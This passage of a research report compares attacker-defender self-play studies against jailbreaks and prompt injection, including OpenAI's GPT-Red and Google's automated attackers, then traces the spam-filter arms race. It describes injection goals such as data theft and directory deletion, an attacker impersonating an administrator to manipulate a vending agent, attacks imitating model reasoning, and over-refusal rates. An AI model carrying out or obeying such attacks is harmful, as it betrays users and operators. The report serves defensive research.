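An older experiment ran longer and had a small relapse. In *Defending Jailbreak Prompts via In-Context Adversarial Game*, Zhou, Han and colleagues (2024) changed only the written instructions, not the models' weights. They started with 80 jailbreaks written by people. In each round, one language model compared failed jailbreaks with similar ones that worked, identified what made the difference, and revised the failed ones. Another analyzed the successful attacks and added rules to the defender's standing instructions. They ran ten rounds on each of four models.

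Zhou and colleagues tracked progress with the original 80 jailbreaks. The jailbreaks' success rate fell sharply at first and leveled off after about five rounds. For one model, Vicuna, it rose slightly after the third round, then settled a little above its first-round level. They explain that the defense had shifted toward new jailbreaks and away from those it had already dealt with. A cycle begins when old attacks recover in this way, although this one went no further in ten rounds.

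The table gives the average success rate of ten kinds of attack on separate test prompts. "Round 0" is a defense written from the original jailbreaks, before the attacker has learned anything.

| | No defense | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-3.5** | 40.7% | 0.9% | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| **Vicuna** | 64.5% | 55.7% | 51.7% | 51.8% | 50.6% |
| **Mistral** | 75.6% | 57.3% | 57.3% | 56.0% | 58.5% |

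Most of the improvement came before the contest started. For Mistral, ten rounds against a learning attacker brought no improvement, and the contest settled with more than half the attacks working. Zhou and colleagues suggest that weaker models provoke stronger attacks, which lead to rules too complicated for those models to follow.

They also tested prompts from the final round's attacker against defenses from several rounds, which gives one row of a cross-time table. Against Mistral, these prompts succeeded 83% of the time at round 0, 79% at round 1, 73% at round 5 and 80% at round 10. The defense had lost some of its earlier progress by round 10, and with 375 prompts the change is probably not due to chance. Over-refusal also rose. The four models refused 31% to 37% of harmless XSTest prompts without a defense and 50% to 55% after ten rounds.

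### When the attacker runs out of variety

A flat success rate can also mean that the attacker has stopped producing new kinds of attacks. *Learning to Attack and Defend*, from Microsoft, describes a run in which this seems to have happened. The attacker and defender, both Alibaba's Qwen models, take turns training for ten steps while the other is held fixed. Their rewards rose and fell, then leveled off at around 500 steps, but the attackers trained this way tended to end up using a narrow set of framings.

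GRPO encourages this because it reinforces attempts that score above their group's average. Suppose that setting a request in fiction works 30% of the time and every other framing works 20% of the time. Fictional attempts beat the average more often, so the attacker writes more of them, until almost every attempt is fiction. Once the defender learns to refuse fiction, all the attempts in a group fail, and GRPO provides no learning signal when every attempt in a group earns the same reward. The attacker can't shift toward a framing that still works, because it no longer tries any. The contest then appears to have settled, even though the other framings may still work 20% of the time.

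The test results fit this account but don't prove it. *Learning to Attack and Defend* compares its defenders with two trained by methods described in the previous section: Liu and colleagues' Self-RedTeam, in which a single model plays both attacker and defender, and Paulus and colleagues' AdvGame. All the defenders start from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The first three columns give attack success rates, and the last gives the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the model answers.

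| | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak | DAN | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original model** | 23.7% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 95.6% |
| **Self-RedTeam** | 22.0% | 41.1% | 36.6% | 82.8% |
| **AdvGame** | 1.2% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 81.2% |
| ***Learning to Attack and Defend*, 7-billion attacker** | 2.0% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 95.6% |
| ***Learning to Attack and Defend*, 14-billion attacker** | 1.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 93.6% |

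The defender that trained against the larger attacker looked almost perfect on WildGuardTest, but the DAN jailbreaks, which people had circulated online, still succeeded 24% of the time. The Microsoft study suggests that the narrow range of training attacks may be why. AdvGame did much better on DAN and WildJailbreak, but it refused more harmless XSTest prompts. Self-RedTeam made little difference on two of the three tests and refused nearly as many harmless prompts as AdvGame.

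Two existing remedies did not solve collapse. One increased variety slightly but was hard to tune, and the other kept the attacker's wording varied but left its dominant strategy unchanged. *Learning to Attack and Defend* instead proposes rewarding new strategies directly.

The curves can also flatten because the attacker is weak. When both models started without practice, the defender dominated, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. The Microsoft group therefore trained the attacker alone first. Skipping this step raised the average attack success rate on WildJailbreak from about 22% to 32% over three repetitions. The repetitions varied widely, with a standard deviation of 17 points, so a single run is weak evidence about any method.

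Markasserithodi and colleagues found that training a defender against one attack, PAIR, gave it almost no protection against another, PAP, which relies on persuasion. They repeated their first round with prompts from PAIR instead of their own attacker's rewordings. The resulting defender cut PAIR's harm score by 87% on one collection of requests and 72% on the other. Against PAP, the harm score rose 1% on one collection and fell 8% on the other, so testing only with PAIR would have made the defender look much safer than it was.

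Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Pressure*, found the same collapse. A single attacker and a single defender settle on one strategy, and then both stop learning. The defender's training reward keeps rising anyway, so it can't be used to detect the stall. They tried to prevent the collapse by training four attackers and four defenders. Every 50 rounds, their method discards the weakest, judged partly by how much it differs from the others, and replaces it with a variation on the survivors.

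Most of the work by Pahwa and colleagues concerns computer code. The attacker hides a security flaw in a change to a program, and the defender reviews the change. When the researchers stopped both discarding weak members and rewarding difference, 5 of 12 runs collapsed instead of 1.

They then applied the method to jailbreaks, with a guard model as the defender. Without a guard, 36.0% of attacks on the target model succeeded. A guard trained only on fixed examples let 9.2% through, and one trained together with a single attacker let 8.2% through. With populations of four, the rate fell to 5.9%, or 4.6% with an improved way of comparing the members' results. Most of the improvement over fixed examples therefore appeared only with populations. The guards refused 3.5% to 3.9% of harmless XSTest prompts, so stricter refusal doesn't explain the gain.

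### Old attackers against new defenders

Pahwa and colleagues ran a cross-time test on their 1,000-round code experiment, and the results show escalation. The attackers' success rate at hiding a flaw from the original defenders, saved at the start, rose from 19% to 37%. The defenders' accuracy against the original attackers rose from 62% to 89%, where guessing would score 50%. In the full table, later versions of each side did better against earlier versions of the other. Against the current defenders, the attackers succeeded about 14% of the time throughout, with no detectable trend, so that figure alone would suggest the contest had settled. The first invented table in this report's opening section has the same flat diagonal.

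The table can't rule out some cycling, because each entry is based on 120 attempts and has an uncertainty of 4 to 9 percentage points. Pahwa and colleagues calculate that with this much noise, the defenders in nearly every pair would each appear to beat the other against some attacker, even if no real cycle existed, so they don't count such pairs as evidence of a cycle.

The cross-time table covers only code, which also differs from jailbreaks in ways that matter here. The attacker is told which kind of flaw to insert and where, so it can vary only how the flaw is disguised. An attack counts only if a real exploit runs, so the attacker can't win by fooling a judge.

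*DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the fullest cross-time test for jailbreaks. The defender is a guard model that labels each prompt safe or unsafe. The attacker keeps a written collection of strategies and doesn't retrain its weights. It gathers new strategies from public sources, combines and varies old ones, and revises those that fail. A new strategy enters the collection only if it is different enough from the others and works at least 80% of the time on a small test model. The collection grew from 50 strategies to 200 over 20 rounds, while the guard retrained on the resulting attacks.

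Qi and colleagues saved the attacker and the guard at seven stages and tested every attacker against every guard, with up to 60 attempts per request. Later attackers did better against earlier guards. For example, the attacker with 150 strategies beat the first saved guard on 84% of requests. Later guards also resisted earlier attackers better. This is escalation again, with no sign that old attacks came back.

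The design makes that result likely, however. The attacker keeps every strategy that works, so the guard continues to face old strategies along with new ones. This is in effect a form of replay, which reduces cycling. The experiment shows that attacker and guard can escalate for 20 rounds when old strategies are kept, but not what would happen if they weren't. Pahwa and colleagues' result is more informative about that case, because their populations trained against current opponents.

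Round counts are also hard to compare. Pahwa and colleagues generate two attacks per round, so a full code run of 1,000 rounds produces 2,000. Markasserithodi and colleagues' attacker writes 8,000 rewordings in a single pass through its training requests. Their three rounds involved far more attacks but gave the attacker and defender far fewer chances to react to each other, and cycling depends on those reactions.

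Qi and colleagues also tested the guard on whole families of attack that neither side saw in training. These attacks got past the first saved version of the guard 54% of the time and the last version 26% of the time. They got past a guard trained only against the original 50 strategies 49% of the time. Finding new strategies throughout training therefore helped against unfamiliar attacks, but a quarter of them still worked, even though they were fixed prompts that weren't adapted to the guard.

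The gain from letting both sides evolve was smaller on standard tests. The final guard caught 95.0% of harmful prompts on average, while a guard trained against an unchanging attacker with all 200 strategies caught 92.5%. Much of the benefit apparently came from simply having a strong and varied attacker.

Over-refusal depended heavily on the training mix. The attacker disguised harmless requests as well as harmful ones, so the guard couldn't succeed by blocking anything that looked disguised. On one set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the guard let through 80%. When trained without the disguised harmless requests, it let through 59%, and when trained without any harmless requests, 25%. Both changes also made the guard catch more harmful prompts, so they would have looked like improvements in a study that measured only attack success.

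### Attackers from outside the contest

None of the five studies in the table below reports training a new attacker from scratch against its finished defender, the test that would expose a collapse.

| | Rounds | New attacker trained on final defender | Cross-time test | Over-refusal measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Zhou and colleagues** | 10 | No | One row | Yes |
| **Markasserithodi and colleagues** | 3 | No | No | After round 1 only |
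| ***Learning to Attack and Defend*** | About 500 steps, switching sides every 10 | No | No | Yes |
| **Qi and colleagues** | 20 | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Pahwa and colleagues** | 1,000 | No | Yes, for code | Yes |

The nearest substitute is an attack by another group. Qi and colleagues tested their attacker on four released defenders that had already been trained against other attackers. Three came from *MAGIC* and one from Lifelong Safety Alignment, a 2025 method that also trains an attacker and a defender in turn. Qi and colleagues' attacker had up to 60 attempts at each request and could adjust its choice of strategies to the target.

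| Defender | Requests on which an attack succeeded | Average attempts per request |
|---|---|---|
| ***MAGIC*, Qwen 7B** | 100% | 2.8 |
| ***MAGIC*, Qwen 14B** | 100% | 6.3 |
| ***MAGIC*, Llama 8B** | 97% | 12.5 |
| **Lifelong Safety Alignment** | 92% | 20.6 |

Attackers succeeded in about 36% of attempts against the weakest of these defenders and 4% against the strongest, and even the strongest did little to stop an attacker with 60 tries. These contests may have settled, but not into the state described in the theorems, where no attacker can do better.

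The comparison favors the attacker in one respect, because Qi and colleagues had screened their strategies on the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from which the first *MAGIC* defender is derived. The attacker broke that defender fastest, but it also broke the Llama defender, which comes from a different model family.

*MAGIC* first trained its attacker on examples of 20 ways to reword a request, because an ordinary model often refuses to write attacks. The attacker later combined methods in ways the examples didn't contain, but it still tried a narrower range of attacks than an outsider would.

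La Malfa and colleagues found that sharing weights between the attacker and defender can produce a weaker attacker, so how well a defender does against its training partner also depends on how the two were built.

Training a fresh attacker would not take much computing power at this scale. Markasserithodi and colleagues ran all their experiments on a single graphics processor. A complete jailbreak run in Pahwa and colleagues' experiments, with all eight models learning, takes about six hours on a machine with four graphics processors.

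## Attack generators trained at AI companies

OpenAI announced an attack generator called GPT-Red in July 2026. Wallace and colleagues trained it with about as much computing power as the company uses for the reinforcement learning stage of a recent production model, and they describe this as the largest documented safety training run. GPT-Red started from the weights of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, so it began with far more skill than the 7- and 14-billion-parameter attackers in the academic experiments.

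Most of this effort went into prompt injection. An indirect injection is hidden in material the model reads while working. In a direct injection, the user types a message that tries to override a developer's rule, such as never revealing a PIN. Wallace and colleagues say GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse, on attacks spread over several messages, and on attacks hidden in images.

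OpenAI trains its models to rank instructions by source, putting system and developer instructions above the user's, and the user's above anything a tool returns. A model can therefore reject many prompt injections because of where they come from, without judging whether the request is harmful. A jailbreak comes from the user, who is entitled to ask for things, so the model has to judge the request itself. This should make prompt injections easier to defend against than jailbreaks, so GPT-Red's results may not apply to refusal.

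### What the attacker may do, and what it earns

For an indirect attack, GPT-Red can change one tool response, such as a single search result, or a few ordinary files, but not privileged files, such as the one holding the user's standing instructions. It usually sees the user's latest message and the original text at the point of attack. It has no access to the defender's weights, but it can test a limited number of attacks. After a test, it sometimes sees everything the defender did, and often the probabilities the defender gave to each piece of text, which is more than most outside attackers would get.

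GPT-Red's goals include stealing simulated private data, running untrusted code and deleting directories. Ordinary programs and language-model judges check that each attack stays within the limits, and attacks that break them get no reward. Without these checks, training would reward GPT-Red for editing things that no real attacker could reach.

The two sides' rewards are usually not exact opposites. GPT-Red earns its reward when a valid attack achieves its goal, while the defender has to resist the attack and also finish the user's task. A defender that stopped work whenever it suspected an attack would lose the reward for finishing. This removes the incentive to become La Malfa and colleagues' useless defender, which is safe because it refuses everything. In the jailbreak tasks, however, the attacker tries to raise a harmfulness score and the defender tries to lower it, so a defender with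 no other training could succeed perfectly by refusing everything.

For many direct injections, a short program can determine whether the attacker won, for example by checking whether the PIN appears in the reply. An attacker can learn to exploit gaps even in these checks. In one task, the developer's rules banned symbols and pictograms. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the program counted the Chinese characters as a violation. OpenAI later revised the grading of these tasks to remove such ambiguities.

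### One pass through the loop

At the start of each pass, the training program picks a task, with its conversation and files, and one of several defenders. It also picks where the attack will go and a goal that makes sense there. GPT-Red then repeatedly tests its attack on that defender and revises it until it settles on a final version or runs out of time.

Only the final version counts toward the rewards. If it passes the validity checks, the training program inserts it at the chosen place and the defender continues from there. The program then scores both sides and updates them with reinforcement learning.

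The trial runs make the attacker considerably stronger. Wallace and colleagues tested an attacker without this training, comparing independent attempts with an equal number of sequential ones that could each build on the last. The sequential attempts succeeded on more of the test cases, and their advantage grew with the number of attempts. GPT-Red also writes programs that test many variations of an attack in parallel.

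### Why one defender was not enough

In preliminary runs against a single defender, the attacker collapsed onto one kind of attack because an attack that reliably beat that defender earned as much reward as ten different ones. Against many defenders, each resistant to different attacks, no single attack works on all of them, so the attacker has to use its trial runs to find out what the current defender is weak against.

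To check this, Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine defenders with fixed weights, then tried the attacks that worked on each defender against the other eight. Many failed, so the attacker had been fitting its attacks to its opponent. Pahwa and colleagues got a similar benefit from populations of attackers and defenders, on a much smaller scale.

Wallace and colleagues also trained attackers against a fixed defender. These attackers became better at beating the defender they practiced on but worse against others, and they were more likely to collapse onto one strategy. A defender that keeps changing seems to stop the attacker from specializing in one model's weaknesses. Defenders trained against a learning attacker also improved faster, and ended up more robust on held-out tests, than defenders trained against a fixed one, even when the fixed attacker could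 use trial runs.

GPT-Red's skill carries over to targets it never trained on. Andon Labs, a company that builds AI-run shops, had set up an AI agent to run a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red practiced on a simulation of this agent and then attacked the real one. It got the price of an expensive item cut to 50 cents by posing as a trusted administrator. It also achieved its two other goals, one of which was to cancel another customer's order.

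In a copy of a 2025 prompt-injection competition, GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human competitors, according to OpenAI's announcement. Part of that lead comes from the trial runs, since GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human testers without trial runs and much better with them.

### Reading the curves

The evidence on how the contest develops comes from smaller, controlled runs. In these, an internal OpenAI model trained to be helpful without refusing attacked one of the smaller GPT-5 models with direct injections.

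The attacker's success rate rises when the attacker finds a strategy, falls when the defender learns to resist it, and rises again when the attacker moves on to another. This pattern alone is consistent with both cycling and escalation, because the success rate also rises and falls in the two-disguise game as the attacker alternates between A and B. The pattern does rule out settling, at least while it continues.

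The order in which strategies appeared suggests escalation. Crude attempts to override the developer's rules came early, and more elaborate attacks, such as text that imitates the defender's private reasoning, appeared only later. If the contest were cycling, the crude attacks should have come back once the defender stopped training on them.

The cross-time test is stronger evidence against cycling. Later attackers beat nearly every saved defender more often than earlier attackers did, whether the defender came from earlier or later in the run. A cycling attacker would sometimes have returned to an old strategy and done badly against defenders that had learned to resist it. The defender's robustness to held-out attacks also rose almost steadily, when it should have dropped sometimes if the defender had been losing old defenses as it learned new ones.

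That makes escalation the best description of these runs, but the test compares only earlier and later copies of the same attacker model, so it can't reveal a weakness to kinds of attack that this model never produces. The runs may also have been too short to show a late shift to cycling, like the one in the experiments with bacteria and phages. A defender that can usually identify an injection by its source may also have less need to give up one defense for another than a defender that must tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

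### GPT-5.6 against an attacker that stood still

OpenAI finished training GPT-Red before using it to generate injections for training GPT-5.6, which was released in July 2026. GPT-5.6 was not one of the defenders in GPT-Red's self-play, so this was a single, very large update to the defender while the attacker stayed fixed. OpenAI had made smaller updates of this kind, using weaker versions of GPT-Red, to each production model since GPT-5.2 (according to the paper) or GPT-5.3 (according to the announcement).

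The table gives the main results for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models. Some rows count successful attacks and others count attacks resisted.

| Test | Earlier models | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-Red's indirect injections: share of attempts that succeed** | Higher for each release back to GPT-5.3 | Below 4% |
| **GPT-Red's direct injections: share of attempts that succeed** | | 0.05% |
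| **Attacks that imitate the model's reasoning: share resisted** | 5.2% (GPT-5.1) | 95.9% |
| **Held-out indirect attacks and tasks: share resisted** | | Just over 50% to 89%, depending on the set |

The last row is the hardest test. Wallace and colleagues ranked GPT-Red's attacks by strength, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held back one collection of tasks from each area, and the whole area of agentic coding, in which the model works on a software project by itself. On some of these sets, GPT-5.6 still failed against almost half the attacks. Errors in the tests account for part of that, because mislabeled and ambiguous cases keep any model from a perfect score. The attacks were also chosen for their strength, so the failure rates are a poor guide to how often an ordinary user would encounter a successful attack.

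The rate below 4% comes from a repeat of the 2025 competition and is the share of attempts that succeeded. It isn't comparable to the 84% for GPT-5.1, which is the share of scenarios in which at least one attack worked. If each attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, an attacker would succeed at least once in ten tries about a third of the time. GPT-Red's attempts aren't independent, because it learns from its failures. But the test left out the additional safeguards used with deployed models, so it overstates how often real attackers would succeed.

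The comparison with earlier models favors GPT-5.6 because GPT-Red had trained against OpenAI's models up to GPT-5.5 but not against GPT-5.6, and GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. Some drop in GPT-Red's success rate was therefore almost certain. In the invented tables at the start of this report, the success rate falls to 10% every time the defender has just moved, whether the contest is escalating or going in circles. The success rate of a new GPT-Red trained against GPT-5.6 would be more informative.

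The decline across the earlier releases is better evidence, because none of them had trained on attacks from the finished GPT-Red. Each release was harder for GPT-Red to break than the one before, whereas a cycle would have made some newer models easier to break than older ones. Wallace and colleagues also took attacks saved from GPT-Red's training and replayed them on versions of GPT-5 that GPT-Red had not trained against. The attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on the earlier models.

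All of this relies on a company testing its model with its own attacker. Any kind of attack that GPT-Red doesn't produce will be missing from GPT-5.6's training and from most of its tests. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find whole classes of attack that GPT-Red has missed. GPT-5.6 resisted all the human competitors' attacks, but the competitors had written them for older models.

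TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) pointed out that the gap between direct and indirect attacks is also large. GPT-Red's injections almost always fail when someone types them into a chat window. The defense results are weaker for agents that read outside material, where a successful injection can also do the most damage.

### GPT-6 and a check from outside

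OpenAI continued the approach with its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, the share of GPT-Red's indirect injections that failed rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which cut successful attacks by a factor of 18. On direct injections the figure reached 99.99%, and OpenAI calls that test saturated.

Two older tests had already followed the same pattern. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.1 resisted 64.9% of a set of known injections delivered through connected services such as email, GPT-5.2 resisted 97.1% and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them. On a set with stronger attacks, the figure rose from 42.3% for GPT-5.1 to 91.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 94.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra, a cheaper model. OpenAI dropped both sets with GPT-6 because recent models score too well on them. On each, the contest appeared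 to settle in the defender's favor within months, while GPT-Red was still finding attacks that worked.

The system card includes one test with attacks from outside the company. Gray Swan, a security company that runs public attack competitions, tried 1,810 indirect injections collected in early 2026. At least one attack succeeded within 15 attempts in an estimated 8.5% of cases against Astra, down from 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. If the attempts were independent, the success rate per attempt would be about 0.6% for Astra and 2.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, or 3.5 times lower for Astra.

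So the gain against outside attacks was real, but much smaller than the 18-fold gain against GPT-Red. The two tests use different tasks, and the conversion to single attempts is rough, so the exact ratio between the two gains means little. Still, one would expect a gap in this direction if part of the improvement were specific to GPT-Red's style of attack. Even Gray Swan's test may overstate Astra's robustness, because competitors wrote those attacks months before its release and nobody adapted them to it.

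### Google's standing attackers

Google had built a similar routine for its Gemini models a year earlier. Google DeepMind (2025) explains that an automated system constantly attacks Gemini because searching for weaknesses by hand is slow and inefficient, especially when models change quickly. The system concentrates on indirect prompt injection, and Google uses the results to defend the model.

The system runs a suite of adaptive attacks against past, current and future versions of Gemini. Each attack searches for prompts that work on the version being tested, so a new version can't pass just because it learned last year's successful prompts, as it could with a fixed test. Running the same methods on old and new versions also shows whether the model is getting harder to break. It can't show how well an entirely new method would work, a difficulty OpenAI also has with GPT-Red.

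Google describes an equally open-ended process for Workspace, its email and office software. Human testers and others look for new kinds of injection, and the company catalogs what they find so that it can defend against these methods before attackers use them. OpenAI likewise plans to keep automated attackers running for as long as GPT-5.6 is in use, so neither company seems to be planning for the contest to settle down.

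### Refusals improved later

GPT-5.6 also offers something close to a natural experiment on jailbreaks, because its refusals received less of GPT-Red's training than its resistance to prompt injection did. That resistance improved enormously, but when OpenAI tested refusals with adaptive jailbreaks spread over several messages, GPT-5.6 Sol performed about as well as recent predecessors, including GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on updated versions released that August, found no clear improvement either. Robustness to injections evidently did not carry over to refusals.

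OpenAI treats these jailbreak results as provisional because it is still changing the test. A model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of a set number of attempts, so the judge also has to be right every time. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 200, a model that never gave unsafe help would still have a 39% chance of failing a test of 100 attempts.

The result was flat even though OpenAI had run a large automated search for universal jailbreaks before releasing GPT-5.6. The search used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, on a single A100, a common AI processor. But OpenAI explains in an account of its preparations for Astra that for GPT-5.6 it mainly strengthened the cyberattack safeguards around the model, such as classifiers that detect misuse. For Astra it put more work into the model's own refusals.

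OpenAI tested Astra on a fixed set of jailbreaks that GPT-Red and other attack generators had written against earlier models. The jailbreaks covered biological, violent and cyberattack requests, and Astra refused more of them than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Older models do badly on prompts chosen to break them, so the comparison exaggerates Astra's progress. To test whether Astra had only learned the style of its training attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attack generator that had supplied no training data, and Astra's refusal rates were still high. Astra also did better than earlier models against attackers that adapt over several messages, even though these attackers were quite different from the ones used in training.

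This is one round of improvement in refusals, which is too few to tell escalation from the first half of a cycle. OpenAI reruns jailbreaks from earlier testing periods against Astra, which directly checks whether old weaknesses have come back. Astra also refused fewer harmless requests than GPT-5.6, so its extra robustness did not come from refusing more indiscriminately.

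## Spam filters in use: two decades of records

OpenAI has published one round of improvements to its models' refusals and several to their defenses against prompt injection, while operators of spam filters have been retraining their filters since the late 1990s. Spam is also easy to collect, because anyone with an exposed email address receives it. Several researchers have studied large archives of it to see which tricks disappeared, which lasted and which came back.

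These archives contain very little legitimate mail because people prefer to keep it private. They can show how spam changed, and sometimes whether an old filter would have caught it, but not how many legitimate messages the filter would also have blocked.

### Change that filters did not cause

Spam also changes for reasons unrelated to filters. In *"In vivo" spam filtering* (2003), Fawcett examined an archive that received about 146 spam messages a week during 2002 and looked for words that were unusually frequent in particular weeks. Words such as "free" and "click" recurred all year, while others came in bursts. The words "nigeria", "lagos" and "beneficiary" peaked together in week 18, during a wave of advance-fee fraud, and "Christmas" peaked late in the year. In April 2003, sellers of playing cards that showed Iraq's most wanted men flooded the internet with advertisements, and within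 months few of the words peculiar to that campaign were still useful for detecting spam.

This is concept drift, and it can look like cycling. Christmas spam returns every December whether or not filters blocked it the year before. A returning topic is therefore weak evidence about how spammers and filters adapt to each other, much weaker than a returning method of disguising spam.

Up to the time Fawcett wrote, the disguises he describes had escalated. Early spam had predictable subject lines, which simple filters could match. When filters began scanning the message body too, spammers broke up telltale words with punctuation or invisible HTML tags, the formatting codes used in web pages. Some filters then removed this clutter before scanning and counted it as further evidence of spam, while still blocking undisguised messages. But Fawcett's word counts cover only one year of one archive,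 so they can't show how long such a sequence lasts.

### Which tricks died out

Most of the longer studies use SpamAssassin, a free filter with hundreds of handwritten rules. Each rule checks for one feature, such as a subject line in capitals, and adds to a message's score if the feature is present. The filter normally labels a message as spam if the total exceeds 5. Running the rules over a dated archive shows how common each trick was in each month.

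In 2006, Calton Pu and Steve Webb studied spammers' tricks in about 1.4 million messages collected over three years. They sorted the tricks into those that had died out, those that coexisted with the filters, and those that followed a mixed or erratic course. Irwin and Friedman, in *Spam Construction Trends*, did the same with 169,274 messages received in South Africa between July 2003 and August 2007.

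| | Died out | Coexisted | Mixed or erratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pu and Webb** | 48% | 13% | 39% |
| **Irwin and Friedman** | 51% | 31% | 18% |

About half the tricks died out in both studies, which points toward escalation, but the figure is less reliable than it looks. Pu and Webb didn't publish their exact criteria, so Irwin and Friedman wrote their own. Under these, a trick missing from the final month couldn't count as coexisting. Unless its history was very erratic, it counted as extinct, even if spammers had only dropped it for a few weeks. The extinct category also included tricks that hardly appeared in the archive.

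Spammers targeting Hotmail dropped a trick that was easy to detect and made more use of one that was harder to detect. In 2003, about 5% of the spam sent to Hotmail replaced letters with their HTML character codes. Legitimate mail rarely does this, so the trick was easy to detect, and by 2004 it had disappeared. Words can be split with HTML comments or other tags in many more ways, some of them hard to detect, and the share of spam using this trick grew from 7% to 15% over the same period. The average number of tricks per spam message also rose, from 1.33 in 2003 to 1.73 in 2004, according to a Microsoft researcher's finding recorded in conference notes published by Apache.

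In *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, Guerra, Guedes and colleagues (2010) measured how common each spam trick was before and after SpamAssassin gained a rule against it. These are some of the largest increases and decreases.

| Feature | Share of spam before the rule | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| **Fake message ID in the style of Microsoft Outlook** | 23% | 1% |
| **Subject line in capitals** | 13% | 1% |
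| **Illegal characters in the subject line** | 1% | 5% |
| **Sending computer identifies itself by a name made from its numeric address** | 2% | 9% |

Half of the ten persistent features that Guerra and colleagues list concern how the sending computer identifies itself, probably because spammers were increasingly using botnets, networks of hijacked computers, many of them home computers. A spammer can stop writing in capitals at no cost, but finding another way to deliver millions of messages is expensive. If the 9% was still profitable, the sender had no reason to stop just because one filter had detected the spam.

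It is harder to show that the filter caused a trick's decline. Guerra and colleagues credit SpamAssassin's rules with the fall in HTML disguises, but they also report that the fall began at the end of 2003, before the rules first appeared in the June 2004 release. Other filters may have been responsible, or spammers may have dropped the disguises for reasons unrelated to filtering.

### Old filters against new spam

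Guerra and colleagues also came closest to running a cross-time test on real spam. They ran each of six SpamAssassin releases, dating from October 2002 to June 2009, on 2.2 million messages that one archive had collected between 1998 and February 2010. They turned off the rules that consult blacklists because old copies of those lists no longer existed.

The rules introduced in each release matched the most spam around the time of that release and less afterward, except for the 2009 release, which was probably too new to show a decline. The early peak is expected, because developers write rules for the spam they are currently seeing. But if spammers had been rotating through a short list of tricks, the old rules should have become useful again every few years, and in general they didn't.

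Individual releases could become outdated quickly. The January 2007 release was the best of the six on spam from 2006, detecting more than 65% of it, but it detected less than 30% of the spam from 2007.

Grouping the messages by which releases caught them shows a more complicated pattern. The table gives the share of each group that each release detected.

| Group, with its share of the archive | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2007 | 2009 |
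|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Group 1 (12%)** | 18% | 20% | 1% | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| **Group 2 (11%)** | 17% | 15% | 2% | 2% | 33% | 0% |
| **Group 3 (41%)** | 57% | 79% | 83% | 88% | 98% | 97% |
| **Group 4 (36%)** | 7% | 6% | 2% | 22% | 100% | 99% |

If we weight the groups by size, the 2002 release would have caught about 30% of the whole archive and the 2009 release about 87%. The filter had improved against both old and new spam, as we would expect of a defender under escalation.

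But the 2009 release caught almost none of the spam in Group 2, which is mostly from before 2002. Guerra and colleagues suspect that an even earlier filter had nearly eliminated this spam, leaving too little for SpamAssassin's developers to worry about. The developers often removed rules, including 253 of the 636 between the 2007 and 2009 releases. A spammer who revived the right old trick could therefore have gotten past the filter.

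There are hints that some did. Group 2 became slightly more common in the last years of the archive. The share of spam that the 2007 release detected best also rose in 2010. Guerra and colleagues suggest that spammers had noticed the newer release's weakness and gone back to an old tactic. The 2010 rise is the study's best evidence of cycling, but the data for that year cover only two months.

The 2007 and 2009 releases caught at least 99% of Group 4, yet it still made up almost half of all spam in 2010. Its senders hadn't adapted. Some may have been using old bulk-mail software, and others may have been reaching people with weaker filters. The spam games usually have a single opponent who responds to each change, whereas a real filter faces many spammers at different stages, some of them years behind. A developer who concentrates on the most advanced spammers may let the others back in,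 so Guerra and colleagues recommend combining old and new filters, which is a form of replay.

On balance, the record shows escalation, with some risk of cycling where the developers dropped old rules. However, the test does not measure false positives. A filter that kept every rule might have blocked more legitimate mail, and a spam archive would not show this.

### Fifteen years of one archive

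Wang, Irani and Pu studied a longer span of the same archive in *A Study on Evolution of Email Spam Over Fifteen Years* (2013), covering 5.1 million messages from 1998 to 2013. They ran no filters, so their study describes only what spammers did.

Some features of the spam rose and fell. Plain text messages were the majority before 2003, then were about as common as more elaborate formats, and made up more than 80% of spam in the first half of 2013. The share of messages containing web links peaked in 2004, 2008 and 2012 and dipped in 2006 and 2011. The most common topic changed repeatedly after 2004, from software to business, sexual products, free offers and eventually fake account notices, many of which imitated social networks.

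Other features moved in one direction. Spammers used long lists of copied recipients less often, probably because filters treated such lists as a warning sign. The average number of computers that relayed a message on its way to the archive rose from two to almost eight, which may have made the sender harder to trace.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the contest was continuing and that spammers had become more sophisticated and more capricious. The evidence for capriciousness is strong. The return of plain text resembles cycling, but confirming that would require evidence that filters had learned to block plain spam and later lost the ability. A plain message from 2013 might also have carried a disguised link or come from a hijacked account, in which case only its format was old. Guerra and colleagues used the same archive, so any peculiarity in how its addresses attracted spam affects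 both studies. In 2006, for example, one address received so much spam that the total volume spiked.

### How fast the defender responds

Yearly figures leave out most of the moves that spammers and filter makers make. In 2006, spammers began sending stock tips as pictures, which text-based filters couldn't read. According to the Taipei Times (2006), this worked only briefly against the filtering company MessageLabs, which made a digital fingerprint of the pictures and blocked every copy. Spammers elsewhere responded to such fingerprinting by varying the pictures slightly from message to message. Several such rounds can fit between two releases of SpamAssassin.

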